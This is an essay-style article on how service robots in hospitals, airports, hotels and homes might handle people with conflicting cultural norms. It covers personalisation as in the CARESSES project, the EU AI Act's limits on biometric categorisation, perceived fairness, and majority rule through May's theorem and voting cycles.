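# Robots serving several people with conflicting cultural norms in one shared space

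## When people around one robot hold different norms

Service robots guide, carry, clean, greet or answer questions in places such as hospitals, airports, hotels and multicultural homes. The people around one robot often come from different communities and disagree about how it should behave. Sometimes the robot can satisfy all of them. When it can't, its designers or the organisation that runs it must decide whose expectations it will not meet.

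Suppose a robot comes to a hospital bed to tell an elderly woman the time of her scan and ask whether she wants water. As the patient, she expects the robot to speak to her directly. Her eldest son, sitting beside the bed, expects it to speak to him first, because visitors in his family speak first to the eldest son. Behind a thin curtain, another patient is on the phone to his wife and doesn't want anyone to overhear him, especially a robot with a microphone. These are all ordinary expectations, and the robot has perhaps two seconds to respond before its silence also seems rude.

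### Norms, preferences and laws

A norm is a rule of conduct that members of a group expect one another to follow in a given situation. A cultural norm is one that members of a community share but some people present do not. Nationality is only a rough sign of who holds a cultural norm. For example, the son at the bedside may have a sister, raised in the same house, who finds his rule old-fashioned.

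A preference, unlike a norm, involves no mutual expectation. If the patient likes slow speech and the robot talks fast, she is annoyed, but she does not think it has behaved wrongly or expect other patients to share her taste. When the robot passes over her son, he thinks it rude and expects his relatives to agree. Laws differ from norms because a legislature, court or other public authority makes them, and officials can enforce them against people who never accepted them, whereas often only disapproval backs a norm. One rule can be both a law and a norm. A hospital may have a legal duty to keep medical details confidential, and the man behind the curtain would expect discretion from it even without that duty. A robot will have trouble telling a preference from a rule, because a person with either might say "please talk to me first."

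Few people dispute that robots should follow social norms. *Equanimity in HRI* (Sienkiewicz and Indurkhya, 2026) applies to household robots a set of design principles called Calm Technology, which favours devices that demand little attention. One principle is respect for social norms, such as when a robot waits for passengers to leave a lift before it enters. This is an easy case because nearly everyone involved wants the same thing. Sienkiewicz and Indurkhya acknowledge that social rules vary between cultures, and they recommend that designers involve the target user group in design and develop many local solutions. This works where the people around a robot form one group, but a shared ward or a departure gate has no single target group, and a solution that suits one patient may offend another.

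### Privacy, deference and touch

Three areas of conduct produce many of the conflicts. The first is privacy, which Rueben, Grimm and colleagues (2017), in *A Taxonomy of Privacy Constructs for Privacy-Sensitive Robotics*, divided into four branches: informational privacy (over personal information), physical privacy (over personal space, territory and modesty), psychological privacy (over thoughts and values) and social privacy (over contact with other people and influence from them). They note that privacy matters in all human cultures but that the norms for it, and the ways of enforcing them, differ. At an airport gate, for example, one passenger might think it proper for a greeting robot to film everybody so that it can turn to whoever approaches, while the passenger next to her believes nobody should film a stranger's face without asking.

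One theory that Rueben and colleagues review is Helen Nissenbaum's "contextual integrity", which defines a breach of privacy as a breach of the norms for gathering and passing on information in a particular context. It fits the case of the man behind the curtain well, because recording what he tells his wife, even if it is trivial, would break the rules of the ward as he understands them. But the theory depends on the context having norms of its own. If two patients disagree about what the ward's norms are, the same microphone can breach privacy by one patient's norms and not by the other's.

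Deference is the respect people owe to rank, age or role, shown for example in whom they greet first and how they address each person. At a hotel desk, a grandfather may expect to be greeted first because he is the oldest, while his daughter may expect it because she made the booking and is paying.

Touch covers bodily contact and, in practice, closeness. Suppose a household has a robot that helps people out of their chairs. The grandmother doesn't allow any machine to touch her unless she asks, but her grandson believes a decent helper takes an old person's arm without making her ask. Touch also overlaps with privacy, since Rueben and colleagues classify personal space and modesty as physical privacy. They mention that modesty may lead patients to request a doctor of their own sex. Modesty concerns the body even without contact, and they suggest measuring it by asking someone who is alone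 in a room with a staring robot whether they would feel comfortable changing their shirt.

### Two distinctions

A conflict is separable if the robot can resolve it by treating each person differently. It is joint if it concerns one act or setting that affects everyone present. A robot can bow to one traveller and shake hands with the next, but a camera in a room is either on or off for everybody in view.

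The other distinction is whether a norm concerns how its holder should be treated (a norm about oneself) or how someone else should be treated (a norm about others). The grandmother's rule against touch is a norm about herself. Her grandson's rule is also about how she should be treated, so for him it is a norm about others.

The two distinctions cut across each other, as six cases show.

| Situation | Separable or joint | Whose treatment the norms concern |
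| --- | --- | --- |
| Airport: one traveller expects a bow, his colleague a handshake | Separable | Each holder's own |
| Hospital: one patient expects relatives to be there when a robot brings news, a patient in another room expects to hear it alone | Separable | Each holder's own |
| Airport play area: one mother forbids a machine to talk to her child without her consent, a father lets it chat with his | Separable | Somebody else's (the children's) |
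| Hotel lobby: one guest objects to a camera filming him, another expects it to watch over her while she waits alone at night | Joint | Each holder's own |
| Hotel desk: grandfather and daughter both expect the first greeting | Joint | Each holder's own |
| Household: the grandmother refuses touch, the grandson thinks the robot should take her arm | Joint | Her own for her, somebody else's for him |

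In both the play area and the household, somebody holds a norm about other people. The parents' norms apply to different children, so the robot can comply with both parents, but the grandmother's and grandson's norms apply to the same arm. If the mother in the play area came to believe that machines should not talk to any child without a parent's consent, her norm would also apply to the other family's child. The separable conflict would then become a joint one, even though the robot's behavior had not changed. In general, the more people such norms cover, the fewer conflicts a robot can resolve by treating people one at a time.

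If the son at the bedside only wants to be greeted first, the robot can greet him and then speak directly to his mother, which satisfies both. If he believes that news about her health should go through him, his norm is about how she is treated, and it directly conflicts with hers. The man behind the curtain has a norm about how he himself is treated, but the robot can't apply separate norms to him and the patient when it uses its microphone, because listening for the patient's answer will pick up his voice as well.

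Whether a conflict is joint or separable depends partly on the people and partly on the robot's hardware. For example, a robot that shows its question on a screen and takes the answer by a tap doesn't need an open microphone. A designer who can make a joint conflict separable has less to decide later. Computer scientists classify norm conflicts more formally, which matters when programming a robot to detect them.

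### What robots in these places do in 2026

Most of the documented work by hospital robots in 2026 is carrying things. Moxi, a wheeled robot with an arm that fetches and delivers items for nurses, is one of the larger deployments in the United States. Serve Robotics (2026), which announced in January that it was buying Moxi's maker, reported a fleet of nearly 100 robots in over 25 hospital facilities that had made more than 1.25 million deliveries. These are the companies' own figures. In August the maker, Diligent Robotics (2026), began to roll out a second version with upgraded cameras and faster perception for crowded hallways. Other hospital robots carry specimens, medicines and equipment, and PYMNTS's *Robots Give Hospitals More Capacity Without Adding Beds* describes one, launched on 30 September, that moves empty beds. People's Daily's *Medical robots facilitate Beijing Anzhen Hospital's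 smart transformation* reports that more than 20 types of robot help with surgery, dispensing, packaging and logistics at one branch of the hospital.

None of these machines makes conversation at a bedside. The closest thing to the opening scene is still a plan. In *So soll dieser Roboter künftig Pflegekräfte entlasten und Patienten unterhalten*, Müller reports that developers in Germany intend to convert an existing robot, the Workerbot9, to support nursing staff and entertain patients.

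On 24 March 2026, San José Mineta International Airport in California put a humanoid robot called José beside Gate 24 of Terminal B for a four-month pilot. Its maker, IntBot (2026), said it would greet travellers, answer questions and give terminal information in more than 50 languages, in time for World Cup visitors. According to Fox News' *AI robot now helps travelers at San José airport*, José combines vision, audio and language to decide when and how to interact with people. The right choice depends on people's norms as well as their language, so a robot may speak perfect Korean or Portuguese to a family and still address the wrong member first.

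*Kochi airport introduces robot to assist passengers*, in The Tribune, describes a robot that welcomes passengers at the Indian airport and guides them to boarding gates. The operator plans to extend the service to check-in halls next. Falconer (2026) reported on 30 August, in *ANA and avatarin roll out remote passenger support using ‘newme’ robots*, that the Japanese airline ANA is expanding passenger support through robots at regional airports. Staff at Kansai International Airport operate them remotely, so presumably a person still judges whom to address and how.

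Hotels in China's large cities commonly use robots for room delivery, according to New Atlas' *World's first hotel entirely staffed by robots to open in 2027* (2026). In late 2025, a hotel at Shanghai's Hongqiao airport gave a humanoid a wider range of jobs, which include greeting guests, handing over welcome gifts, room delivery, cleaning and luggage, according to Thao's *World’s first hotel staffed by humanoid robots debuts at China’s Shanghai airport* (2025). A humanoid hotel assistant was on trial in Bratislava in July 2026, according to Noviny.sk's *Robot, ktorý vás privíta* (2026). The robotics company Pudu plans a hotel near Shenzhen where robots fill every role, including reception and check-in. It intends to start trials in late 2026 and open the hotel in 2027.

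Homes lag behind. Sienkiewicz and Indurkhya point to high cost and to a lack of perceived need for domestic robots among consumers and businesses.

Conflicting norms are a much bigger problem for some of these jobs than for others. A pharmacy robot working behind a wall doesn't offend anyone's sense of deference. A delivery robot in a corridor raises questions of distance, right of way and what its cameras record. Reception, check-in and guiding raise nearly all the questions about norms, because the robot has to pick out a person, choose how to address them and say things aloud that others may hear. Robots in these jobs also serve groups, such as a party at a hotel desk or a family at a gate. Bedside errands would add the complications of illness, undress and relatives with their own views.

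### Where people accept robots

The broadest 2026 survey on acceptance of robots by workplace was commissioned by Hexagon, which sells measurement and positioning technology to industry and so has an interest in the results. It covered 9,000 adults and 9,000 children in nine countries, with fieldwork in October and November 2025. Hexagon's *People want robots in warehouses and factories not hospitals or schools* (2026) reports that 63% of adults are comfortable with robots helping in factories and warehouses, 45% in hospitals and clinics, and 39% in classrooms. It gives no figure for airports or hotels. The gap is wider by task. 68% of adults would rather have a robot than a human lift and transport heavy items, but only 12% would choose a robot to care for the sick, the elderly or children, and 71% want a human for that. Hexagon's chief technology officer concluded that robots will come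 into wider use through industry, the company's own market. However, an American survey had a similar result. Capelouto's *Americans worry robots will take jobs, but not theirs* (2026) reported in July that most respondents would be comfortable with robots in grocery stock rooms and on loading docks.

Among the tasks listed above, norms seldom clash over lifting and carrying and clash most over care. People are most willing to accept robots for lifting and carrying and least willing to choose them for care, which is a little awkward for the makers of social robots.

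In China, 63% of adults would be comfortable with a robot in the home, compared with 32% in the United Kingdom. Hexagon's *Robot anxiety is highest where robots are least visible* (2026), an earlier release from the same study, reports that 52% of British adults and 29% of South Koreans worry that something might go wrong around robots. These are national averages of comfort, which is closer to a preference than to a norm, and a hotel can't use them to decide what to do when a British guest and a Chinese guest are in the same lobby. The most relevant figure is that 86% of adults call clear rules for what robots can and can't do essential, though they may disagree about what those rules should be.

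There is little direct evidence about people with conflicting cultural norms sharing a robot, and no experiment seems to have tested such people together. Researchers have measured the distances that people from different countries prefer and have interviewed operators in Dubai, but most studies compare cultures separately or look at groups without regard to culture. Many of the arguments about what a robot should do are therefore based on those studies or on how human institutions handle the same problem.

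### Five answers

There are five main candidates for what the robot should do.

- It can treat each person by that person's own norm.
- Under the majority rule, it does what most of the people present, or most people in its training data, hold to be right.
- Under the most-restrictive rule, it does nothing that the norm of any person present forbids.
- It can ask, which means putting the choice to the people affected before it acts.
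- It can follow site policy, a rule that whoever runs the place has fixed in advance and applies to everyone in it.

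## Treating each person by their own norm

Treating each person by their own norm is attractive because the robot may never have to choose between people. It can bow to one traveller and shake his colleague's hand, and neither loses anything. If the robot knew everyone's norms, it would have to choose only when a single action had to serve people whose norms conflict.

Supporters of this approach can argue that most conflicts are separable, meaning that a robot can settle them for one person at a time. It can choose how to greet each person, what to call them, how close to stand, which subjects to raise and how bluntly to ask a question. Nobody seems to have counted how many conflicts are separable, so "most" is a guess, though a plausible one for robots that mainly talk. Good nurses and hotel receptionists already adjust their manner like this, and nursing has a research literature on how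 to do it well.

A robot also has no neutral manner to fall back on. If it waves at everybody and uses first names, it follows the norms of whoever programmed it. *A framework for Culture-aware Robots based on Fuzzy Logic* (Bruno, Mastrogiovanni and colleagues, 2017) points out that designers often set such behaviour implicitly, which makes it hard to adapt later.

A robot that doesn't match a person's norms may be less effective as well as less polite. *Paving the Way for Culturally Competent Robots* (Bruno, Chong and colleagues, 2017) cites experiments in which American and Chinese participants solved a task and could take a robot's advice. Participants trusted the robot more, and worked with it more effectively, when it followed the norms of their own culture. If the same is true on a ward, a patient is more likely to act on a reminder about her tablets when the robot gives it in a way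 she finds proper.

### How the CARESSES robot adapts

The most developed version of this approach comes from CARESSES, a project funded by the EU and Japan that began in 2017 and built a culturally competent robot to care for older people. It used Pepper, a humanoid robot from SoftBank Robotics. In the project's position paper, Bruno and colleagues say that such a robot must have general knowledge about cultural groups, allow for how individuals differ from their group, and be sensitive to both in what it perceives and does.

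Before the robot starts work, specialists in transcultural nursing, the branch of nursing concerned with patients' cultures, write down what people from a given background tend to expect. They can draw on country-level statistics, details about the person's own group, and videos of older people with their caregivers. Engineers turn this into a database, and the robot bases its starting guess on the part that fits its user.

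The robot then uses the guess to plan. A cultural entry can discourage an action, add a step or make one option preferable to another. Bruno and colleagues illustrate this with three invented women whose robots all aim to help with lunch. For Mrs Smith, who is English, the robot may order food online. For Mrs Yamada, who is Japanese, it may sound her out first and then cook alongside her. For Mrs Christou, a Greek Cypriot, it listens to her talk about cooking and avoids suggesting recipes.

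The robot's last step is to correct its guesses. In another scene it meets Mrs Christou, who is 75 and moved to Britain when she was 20. It guesses from stored information about Greek culture that she will want some respect for her age, so it asks whether she would like to be called Kyria Maria. She says yes, and it keeps using the name. The 2017 design relied on picking out keywords and asking yes-or-no questions because software at the time could process so little natural language. A robot built now would probably use a language model for the conversation, and might use one for its first guess too, but it could still guess, act and correct in the same order.

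This order suits speech much better than touch, because a robot can apologise for a wrong name and withdraw it but can't undo a hug. In the scene, the robot checks the name before using it, but only after hugging Mrs Christou. The scriptwriters have her smile and hug it back. If she had disliked hugs from machines, her objection would have come too late.

### From a culture to a distance

A robot needs numbers for some behaviour, such as how far away to stand. The fuzzy-logic framework turns a rule like "Stand a bit further away from people from individualist countries" into a distance in centimetres. In fuzzy logic, a statement can be true to a degree rather than only true or false, so a country can be somewhat individualist.

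The input is a country's score for Individualism, one of six scales that the social psychologist Geert Hofstede used to compare national cultures. It runs from 0 to 100. A high score means that a society expects people to look after themselves and their immediate families, and a low score means that people can count on a wider group. Bruno and colleagues convert the score into a conversation distance between 45 and 120 cm as follows.

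1. A clustering program sorts the scores of 110 countries and finds two groups, one low and one high. Each score then belongs to both groups to some degree, so a country in the middle is partly low and partly high.
2. Two rules connect the groups to distances. If the score is low, stand close. If it is high, stand far.
3. "Close" and "far" are each a curve over the possible distances. The program caps the "close" curve at the degree to which the score is low and the "far" curve at the degree to which it is high. It lays one over the other and takes the centre of the area underneath. In symbols, the distance is ∫x·m(x)dx / ∫m(x)dx, where m(x) is the height of the combined outline at distance x.

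Arab countries have an average score of 38, which the program converts to a distance of 69.9 cm. It converts Germany's score of 67 to 100.7 cm. When Bruno and colleagues add a rule that men stand further away than women, the program places the robot about 64 cm from an Arab woman, 85 cm from a German woman, 88 cm from an Arab man and 109 cm from a German man.

The same kind of rules could choose how the robot greets each person, based on that person's cultural profile. In the robot's planner, a greeting is an action whose form can be set to spoken words, a gesture such as a wave or a bow, or both. However, the two worked examples cover only distance.

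Bruno and colleagues check their figures against a 2013 experiment in which Arab and German participants placed a small humanoid robot at the distance they wanted for a conversation. The Arab participants put it about 65 cm away and the Germans about 85 cm. The program correctly places the robot closer to Arabs than to Germans, but it puts it about 16 cm too far from the Germans. Getting the order right is also weak evidence for the program, because its rules were partly based on the same experiment. The example shows that a designer can turn a verbal generalisation into a usable number, but not that the number is right for any particular person.

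### The trial in care homes

*The CARESSES Randomised Controlled Trial* (Papadopoulos, Castro and colleagues, 2021) tested the finished system in 2019 in eight care homes in England and one in Japan. Staff nominated 134 residents, and 33 completed the trial after screening, refusals and withdrawals. Of these, 15 identified as English, 15 as Indian and three as Japanese.

The researchers randomly assigned residents to a culturally tailored robot, a generic robot or usual care with no robot. Residents with a robot didn't know which version they had. They had six sessions of up to three hours each over two weeks, during which they could talk to the robot, play games, listen to music, watch videos or call relatives.

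The tailored robot started with the database for the resident's culture. With an English resident it might wave and bring up football or the Second World War. The generic robot had no information about the resident's background, so it might bow to the same person and ask about sumo wrestling or Bollywood films. In the second week both versions adjusted to what the resident told them, but only the tailored one generalised from it. If an English resident said he liked sumo, the tailored robot guessed he might like other Japanese things.

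| Group | Residents | Emotional wellbeing, before and after (0–100, higher is better) | Loneliness, before and after (8–32, higher is lonelier) | Robot's cultural competence as residents rated it, after one and two weeks (0–28) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tailored robot | 12 | 83.0 → 89.3 | 14.9 → 14.3 | 20.8 → 22.4 |
| Generic robot | 11 | 74.2 → 74.9 | 18.8 → 17.2 | 19.5 → 21.3 |
| No robot | 10 | 82.8 → 67.6 | 15.7 → 16.5 | – |

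Emotional wellbeing changed significantly more favourably with the tailored robot than with no robot (p = .019; chance alone would produce a difference this large about 2% of the time). It was the only one of twelve outcomes in that comparison to reach significance, and one such result among twelve tests is not very surprising. Most of the gap came from the residents without a robot, whose average fell by 15 points, while the tailored group's rose by six. Papadopoulos and colleagues suggest that some residents may have felt worse because they wanted a robot and saw others get one. They call the trial exploratory and acknowledge its small sample.

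Only the comparison between the two robots isolates the effect of culture, and it showed no significant difference in health or wellbeing. The unambiguous result closest to significance was p = .066, for how far emotional problems limited residents' usual activities. Papadopoulos and colleagues also report p = .065 for overall mental health, but one of their tables lists that figure under the comparison with usual care.

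Residents rated the tailored robot only about one point higher for cultural competence than the generic robot, which scored 19.5 out of 28 after a week of questions about sumo and Bollywood. Perhaps people forgive a robot's wrong guesses, or 23 people were too few to detect the harm. Either way, the trial gives little support to the idea that such a robot's value depends on guessing a person's culture well.

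Among residents who used the culturally competent robot, the average score for overall mental health rose from 77.6 to 78.4. The statistically significant result came from comparing them with people who had got worse. Middlesex University's publicity, *Culturally competent robots could improve mental health and loneliness in older people* (2020), was more confident, announcing "a significant improvement in their mental health".

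Every resident in the trial had a single room and used the robot privately. The trial therefore tested how well a robot adapts to one person, and it can't show what happens when a second person with different norms is in the room.

### Knowing whose norm is whose

The approach depends on identifying each person's norms. In CARESSES, the robot didn't have to do this itself, because residents told the researchers which culture they belonged to and somebody set it up accordingly. It also had up to 18 hours with each resident to correct itself. A family or a care home could repeat this, but an airport robot meets a stranger for perhaps a minute. It has to rely almost entirely on its first guess, usually with much less information to base that guess on.

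Most experiments on culture and robots sort people by nationality because it is easy to record. Bruno and colleagues treat it only as a hint in their position paper. They write that a nation with a cultural identity isn't necessarily uniform, and they want designers to allow for individual differences to avoid stereotypes. Even as a hint, nationality may not help much. Suppose that individuals vary around the Arab and German averages, which are 20 cm apart, with a standard deviation of 20 cm in each group (a figure invented for illustration). A robot that used one distance for a mixed crowd would typically miss a person's preference by about 22 cm, compared with 20 cm for a robot that knew everyone's group and used the group average. In about a quarter of Arab-German pairs, the Arab participant would want more distance than the German.

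By the framework's own figures, adding gender to the rules moves the robot by about 24 cm, slightly more than the 21 or 22 cm difference between the two cultures. If gender matters as much as nationality, other traits that the rules leave out, such as age or poor hearing, might matter too.

Bruno and colleagues' clustering step also has a technical problem, because it groups countries by how far apart their Hofstede scores are. The researchers describe these scores as ordinal, which means that the scores rank countries but the size of the difference between two scores has no meaning.

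The problem with national scores is clear with migrants. Mrs Christou has spent 55 years in Britain, and it isn't obvious whether the robot should set its distance from her by Greece's score, Britain's or something in between. The script gives her Greek manners because its writers decided that she had kept them. A neighbour with the same passport and history might prefer to be called Maria. Many people like this live in multicultural homes, which are among the places where a robot would most need to judge each person's norms correctly.

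A robot that doesn't know where someone comes from could guess from their face, skin, clothes or accent. It may get the group wrong, and the person may not follow their group's norm. If it identifies the right group 80% of the time, and 70% of that group hold the norm it has on file, it gets both right only 56% of the time. The mistakes also affect some people more than others. A British woman of Indian descent who has lived in Leicester all her life may find that the robot waves to her white colleague but puts its palms together for her. People have probably assumed before that she is foreign, and the robot would repeat their mistake in front of everyone in the lobby.

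### What European law forbids

In the European Union, part of this approach is illegal. Article 5(1)(g) of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, prohibits systems that use biometric data to categorise individual people and so infer their race, religion, philosophical beliefs, political views, sexual orientation, sex life or membership of a trade union (text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5*). The ban applies to placing such systems on the market, putting them into service for this purpose and using them. The provision exempts the labelling and filtering of lawfully acquired biometric datasets, but that exemption doesn't cover a robot that sorts people as they walk up to it.

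According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the European Commission's guidelines list inferring race from a voice, or religion from a face or tattoos, as examples of what the ban forbids. The ban does not cover sorting people by eye or skin colour alone, or by clothing or accessories. A robot that inferred a guest's religion from her headscarf would therefore seem to fall outside the ban, although it might stereotype her just as badly. It could still breach the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which restricts processing data that reveal someone's religion unless an exception such as explicit consent applies.

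The EU AI Act's ban on biometric categorisation, Article 5(1)(g), does not list nationality, language or culture among the traits that systems may not infer. A robot that hears Portuguese and answers in Portuguese is therefore probably allowed, while one that infers race from an accent is not. The ban also doesn't apply to systems that analyse a crowd without singling anyone out, but a robot has to single people out to treat each person by their own norm.

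The Act's definition leaves out categorisation that is both ancillary to another commercial service and strictly necessary for objective technical reasons. A hotel could also argue that its robot sorts guests only as part of checking them in, but the sorting isn't strictly necessary, because a robot can check guests in without guessing their race.

The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. About a year later, the Future of Privacy Forum found that no authority had announced enforcement action under Article 5. The EU amended the article in July 2026, but the reasons given in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) concern non-consensual intimate material and child sexual abuse material, not the sorting of people by race or religion.

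A robot can learn someone's norms most safely if that person supplies them, in a profile, on a booking form or by choosing a language on a screen. The robot then doesn't have to guess from faces, but this covers only people who have been willing to fill something in, and a visitor, such as a son at a parent's bedside, may have no booking.

### Whether different treatment looks unfair

Even if the robot guesses each person's norms correctly, people in a lobby can see it behaving differently towards each of them and may think it is playing favourites.

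Claure, Candon and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Fairness Perceptions in Human-Robot Interaction*, studied how people judge a robot that helps unequally. Forty participants played Space Invaders against one robot while a second robot, a Nao, shot down aliens for either side. In the first round the Nao divided its help equally. In each of the next two it favoured one player for half of the game, either early or late. Participants rated its fairness at different moments by annotating a video of the session, and their judgments depended on when the unequal help occurred. The paper also reviews earlier studies suggesting that people feel less close to a robot, and trust it less, when it gives them less support than it gives others.

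These results don't carry over directly to greetings. Both players in a game want the same help, so giving more to one gives that player an advantage over the other, whereas one traveller wants a bow and the other a handshake. The participants also competed against a robot rather than another person, and the experiment did not vary culture.

The theory behind the study is more useful here. According to Fairness Theory, which Folger and Cropanzano developed for workplaces, people judge an event unfair when it leaves someone worse off, whoever is responsible could have acted differently, and the act breaks a moral principle about how to treat people. In the study's game, the first and third factors together predicted participants' judgments better than all three did.

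By this test, the two travellers have little to complain about. The robot could have greeted them identically, but neither is worse off, and each has received respect in a form he recognises. The main reply to the objection is that people can receive equal respect without identical treatment. Economists similarly call a division envy-free when nobody would rather have somebody else's share, just as the man who got the handshake doesn't want the bow. Claure and colleagues note that equal shares of resources suit some settings, while in others it may be fairer to consider people's needs and contributions.

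The reply is convincing as long as the robot is right about people and they all value what they get. It fails for the woman from Leicester, who lost something when the robot marked her as foreign in front of others instead of waving. It is also weaker for things that everyone values and can compare, such as time, closeness and warmth. Suppose the robot follows the framework and stands 64 cm from one guest and 109 cm from the man beside her. He may have preferred 109 cm when he was alone with it, but now he can see it standing closer to someone else. A designer can reduce this risk by varying the form of the treatment, such as the gesture or the title, while keeping the waiting time and the quality of help the same for everyone. Nobody seems to have tested whether people in a mixed group would accept that as fair.

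### Where separate treatment runs out

The CARESSES design assumes one user. Bruno and colleagues give the example of a robot that can't determine whether a purple object in the fridge is a slice of pig's liver or an aubergine, and they suggest that it use its information about the user's diet. If a vegetarian grandmother shares the fridge with a grandson who eats meat, even complete information about both diets won't be enough to identify the object.

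The same problem arises with actions that affect everyone. The robot's planner searches for a plan that satisfies a set of constraints, such as never cleaning a room while the user is standing in it. It can usually find one when only one person's profile is loaded. When the profiles of the two hotel guests who disagree about the lobby camera are loaded, no plan satisfies both. The planner needs a further rule for choosing which constraint to drop. Neither profile contains such a rule, and learning more about the guests would only confirm that they disagree.

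Personalisation can even create joint conflicts. To treat people separately, the robot has to tell them apart, which generally means watching or listening to everyone nearby and keeping records about them. Bruno and colleagues warn that the database may hold sensitive information about a user's family as well as the user. The man behind the hospital curtain doesn't want a robot to listen to him at all, and he would probably still object if it were listening in order to respect his culture.

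Treating each person by their own norm does not settle a conflict when one person's norm is about how someone else should be treated. In the dispute over whether the robot should take the grandmother's arm, standing back follows her norm but breaks her grandson's. To prefer hers, the robot needs the further principle that a person's norm about themselves outranks anyone else's norm about them. Many people would find that obvious in the grandmother's case, but it is less obvious when a mother's norm protects her four-year-old.

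## Following the majority

When no plan satisfies everyone, a familiar approach is to follow the majority. A robot in a hotel lobby, for example, would keep its camera on if most of the people in view expect it to watch over them, and turn the camera off if most of them object.

Majority rule gives everyone's view the same weight. A regular guest's view of the camera counts as much as a stranger's, and the robot doesn't have to judge whose culture is wiser. The rule is also predictable, because anyone who knows what the others think can work out what the robot will do. People who are outvoted can be told that more people wanted the other option, which is a reason they would probably accept on other occasions.

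Majority rule also wrongs the fewest people. If ten guests disagree about the camera and seven are on one side, a robot that sides with the other three wrongs seven people instead of three. A guest who doesn't know which side she will be on is therefore most likely to get her way if the robot follows the majority. This argument assumes that each guest would be wronged about equally, which is often untrue.

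### May's theorem

The mathematician Kenneth May turned the appeal of majority rule into a proof. May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, considered a group choosing between two options, where each member prefers one, prefers the other or is indifferent. He set four conditions for a voting rule:

- **Decisiveness:** the rule always gives a result, though the result may be a tie.
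- **Anonymity:** if two people swap votes, the result stays the same, so it doesn't matter who cast which vote.
- **Neutrality:** if everyone who wanted the camera on now wants it off, and the reverse, the result flips too. Neither option has a head start.
- **Positive responsiveness:** if an option is tied or winning, and one person shifts in its favour while nobody else changes, that option wins.

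Simple majority is the only rule that meets all four. Each person counts as +1 for "on", −1 for "off" or 0 for indifference. A positive total means on, a negative total means off, and zero is a tie.

The proof starts from anonymity, which means that only the number of people on each side matters. Suppose four people want the camera on and four want it off. If all eight switch sides, the numbers stay the same, so the result must too. But neutrality requires the result to reverse, so it must be a tie, the only result that stays the same when reversed. If one person who wanted the camera off then becomes indifferent, positive responsiveness makes "on" the winner, and "on" keeps winning as more people move towards it. The same steps work for any other numbers.

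A designer who chooses another rule must give up at least one of the theorem's conditions. A robot that lets the eldest person decide breaks anonymity. A robot that leaves the camera off unless everybody accepts it breaks neutrality, because it favours "off" over "on". The theorem does not show that the conditions are right. Someone who believes that filming a stranger needs a justification, and that not filming him needs none, has a good reason to reject neutrality.

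Ties are a practical problem because robots often serve small groups. If each person is equally likely to take either side, two people will tie half the time and four people will tie three-eighths of the time. *LUDIUS* (2026), a benchmark for household robots, includes conflicts between two residents among its tests, and a robot fails if it simply carries out one side's request. A robot that follows the majority would need another rule for ties.

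### Which majority

"The majority" can mean most of the people in the room or most of the people whose judgments trained the robot. Those judgments might come from people paid to rate examples of robot behaviour, or from everyone whose writing went into a language model. A robot that relies on its training may never check which norms most people in the room hold, and its makers may not think of it as following a majority.

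Suppose nine passengers at an airport gate need help from one robot. Six expect it to help the oldest person first, and three expect it to go by order of arrival. Before the launch, the robot's makers asked 1,000 people elsewhere which rule it should follow and trained it on their answers, and 700 chose order of arrival. The robot will start with a grandmother at the back of the queue if it follows the majority at the gate, or with the young man at the front if it follows the majority in its training data. Either way, its makers could truthfully say that it did what most people think is right.

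The arguments for majority rule don't all support the same majority. To wrong as few people as possible at the gate, the robot has to count the people present, because the 700 raters are not there. Predictability favours the majority in the training data, which stays the same when a family of five joins the queue. If the robot counted the people at the gate instead, the family's arrival might change its answer while the grandmother is still talking.

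It is also doubtful that people's views get equal weight when the training data is text from the internet. The Conversation's *Why robots can be culturally insensitive* points out that the internet is still predominantly English, so large language models learn mainly from English text and the cultural assumptions in it. Most people in the world don't speak English. Even among those who do, a person who posts every day supplies far more text than a person who never writes anything. Before its makers adjust it, such a model therefore reflects the views that appear most often in text more closely than the views most people hold. Polling raters with one vote each avoids this problem, but the result then depends on whom the makers recruited.

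### Cycles among three options

May's conditions apply to a choice between two options, so his theorem doesn't cover three or more. A robot with three options can let the majority decide between each pair, but the results may not form a consistent ranking.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla share a hospital ward, and a robot can stay overnight with its camera on, stay with its camera off, or leave. Ana is afraid of falling and wants the robot to watch her. Ben thinks filming people in bed is indecent, but he would like the robot to stay and fetch water. Carla thinks a robot shouldn't be in a room where people are sleeping, but if it has to stay, she wants its camera on so it can see where it is going.

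| | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | Camera on | Camera off | Leave |
| Ben | Camera off | Leave | Camera on |
| Carla | Leave | Camera on | Camera off |

Ana and Carla prefer "on" to "off", Ana and Ben prefer "off" to "leave", and Ben and Carla prefer "leave" to "on". So whichever option the robot chooses, two of the three patients would prefer the same alternative.

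A robot could hold two votes in a row, with the winner of the first facing the remaining option. If it starts with "on" against "off", it leaves. If it starts with "off" against "leave", it stays with the camera on, and if it starts with "leave" against "on", it stays with the camera off. The order of the votes decides the outcome, so the programmer who set that order has chosen the outcome, probably without knowing it.

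*May's Theorem*, a version of the proof written for a computer to check, follows the economist Amartya Sen's extension to more than two options. The extension keeps May's conditions but allows the group's ranking to go round in a circle like this.

Cycles may be rare in practice. If three people ranked three options at random, 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings, or about 6%, would produce a cycle. A cycle can't occur if the options lie along a line, such as the volume of a robot's voice, and each person has a favourite point and likes other points less the further they are from it on either side. Political scientists call such preferences single-peaked. *May's theorem in one dimension* proves that if nobody is indifferent between two options, majority rule then always gives a consistent ranking for an odd number of people. Majority rule is also the only rule that does so while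 treating all people equally, treating all options equally and respecting unanimous preferences. The winner is the median of people's favourite points, which usually differs from the average.

The options can be ordered by how much they involve the robot (it leaves, stays with the camera off, or stays with the camera on). Carla likes the middle option least, which is why the majority preferences among Ana, Ben and Carla form a cycle. Her view is reasonable, so a designer can't assume that people will prefer options closer to their favorite whenever the options can be ordered this way.

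### The same people losing every time

People can tolerate losing some votes if they win others. Suppose a care home has a robot in its lounge, and nine of the twelve residents come from one community and three from another. The residents vote on what language the robot uses for announcements, what music it plays, how loudly it speaks and whether it joins in at meals. If each community votes together, the three lose every vote for as long as they live there.

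The objection is weaker where people's views on different questions are unrelated, because someone who loses on the music may win on the volume. But members of a community tend to share many norms, so cultural minorities are especially likely to keep losing.

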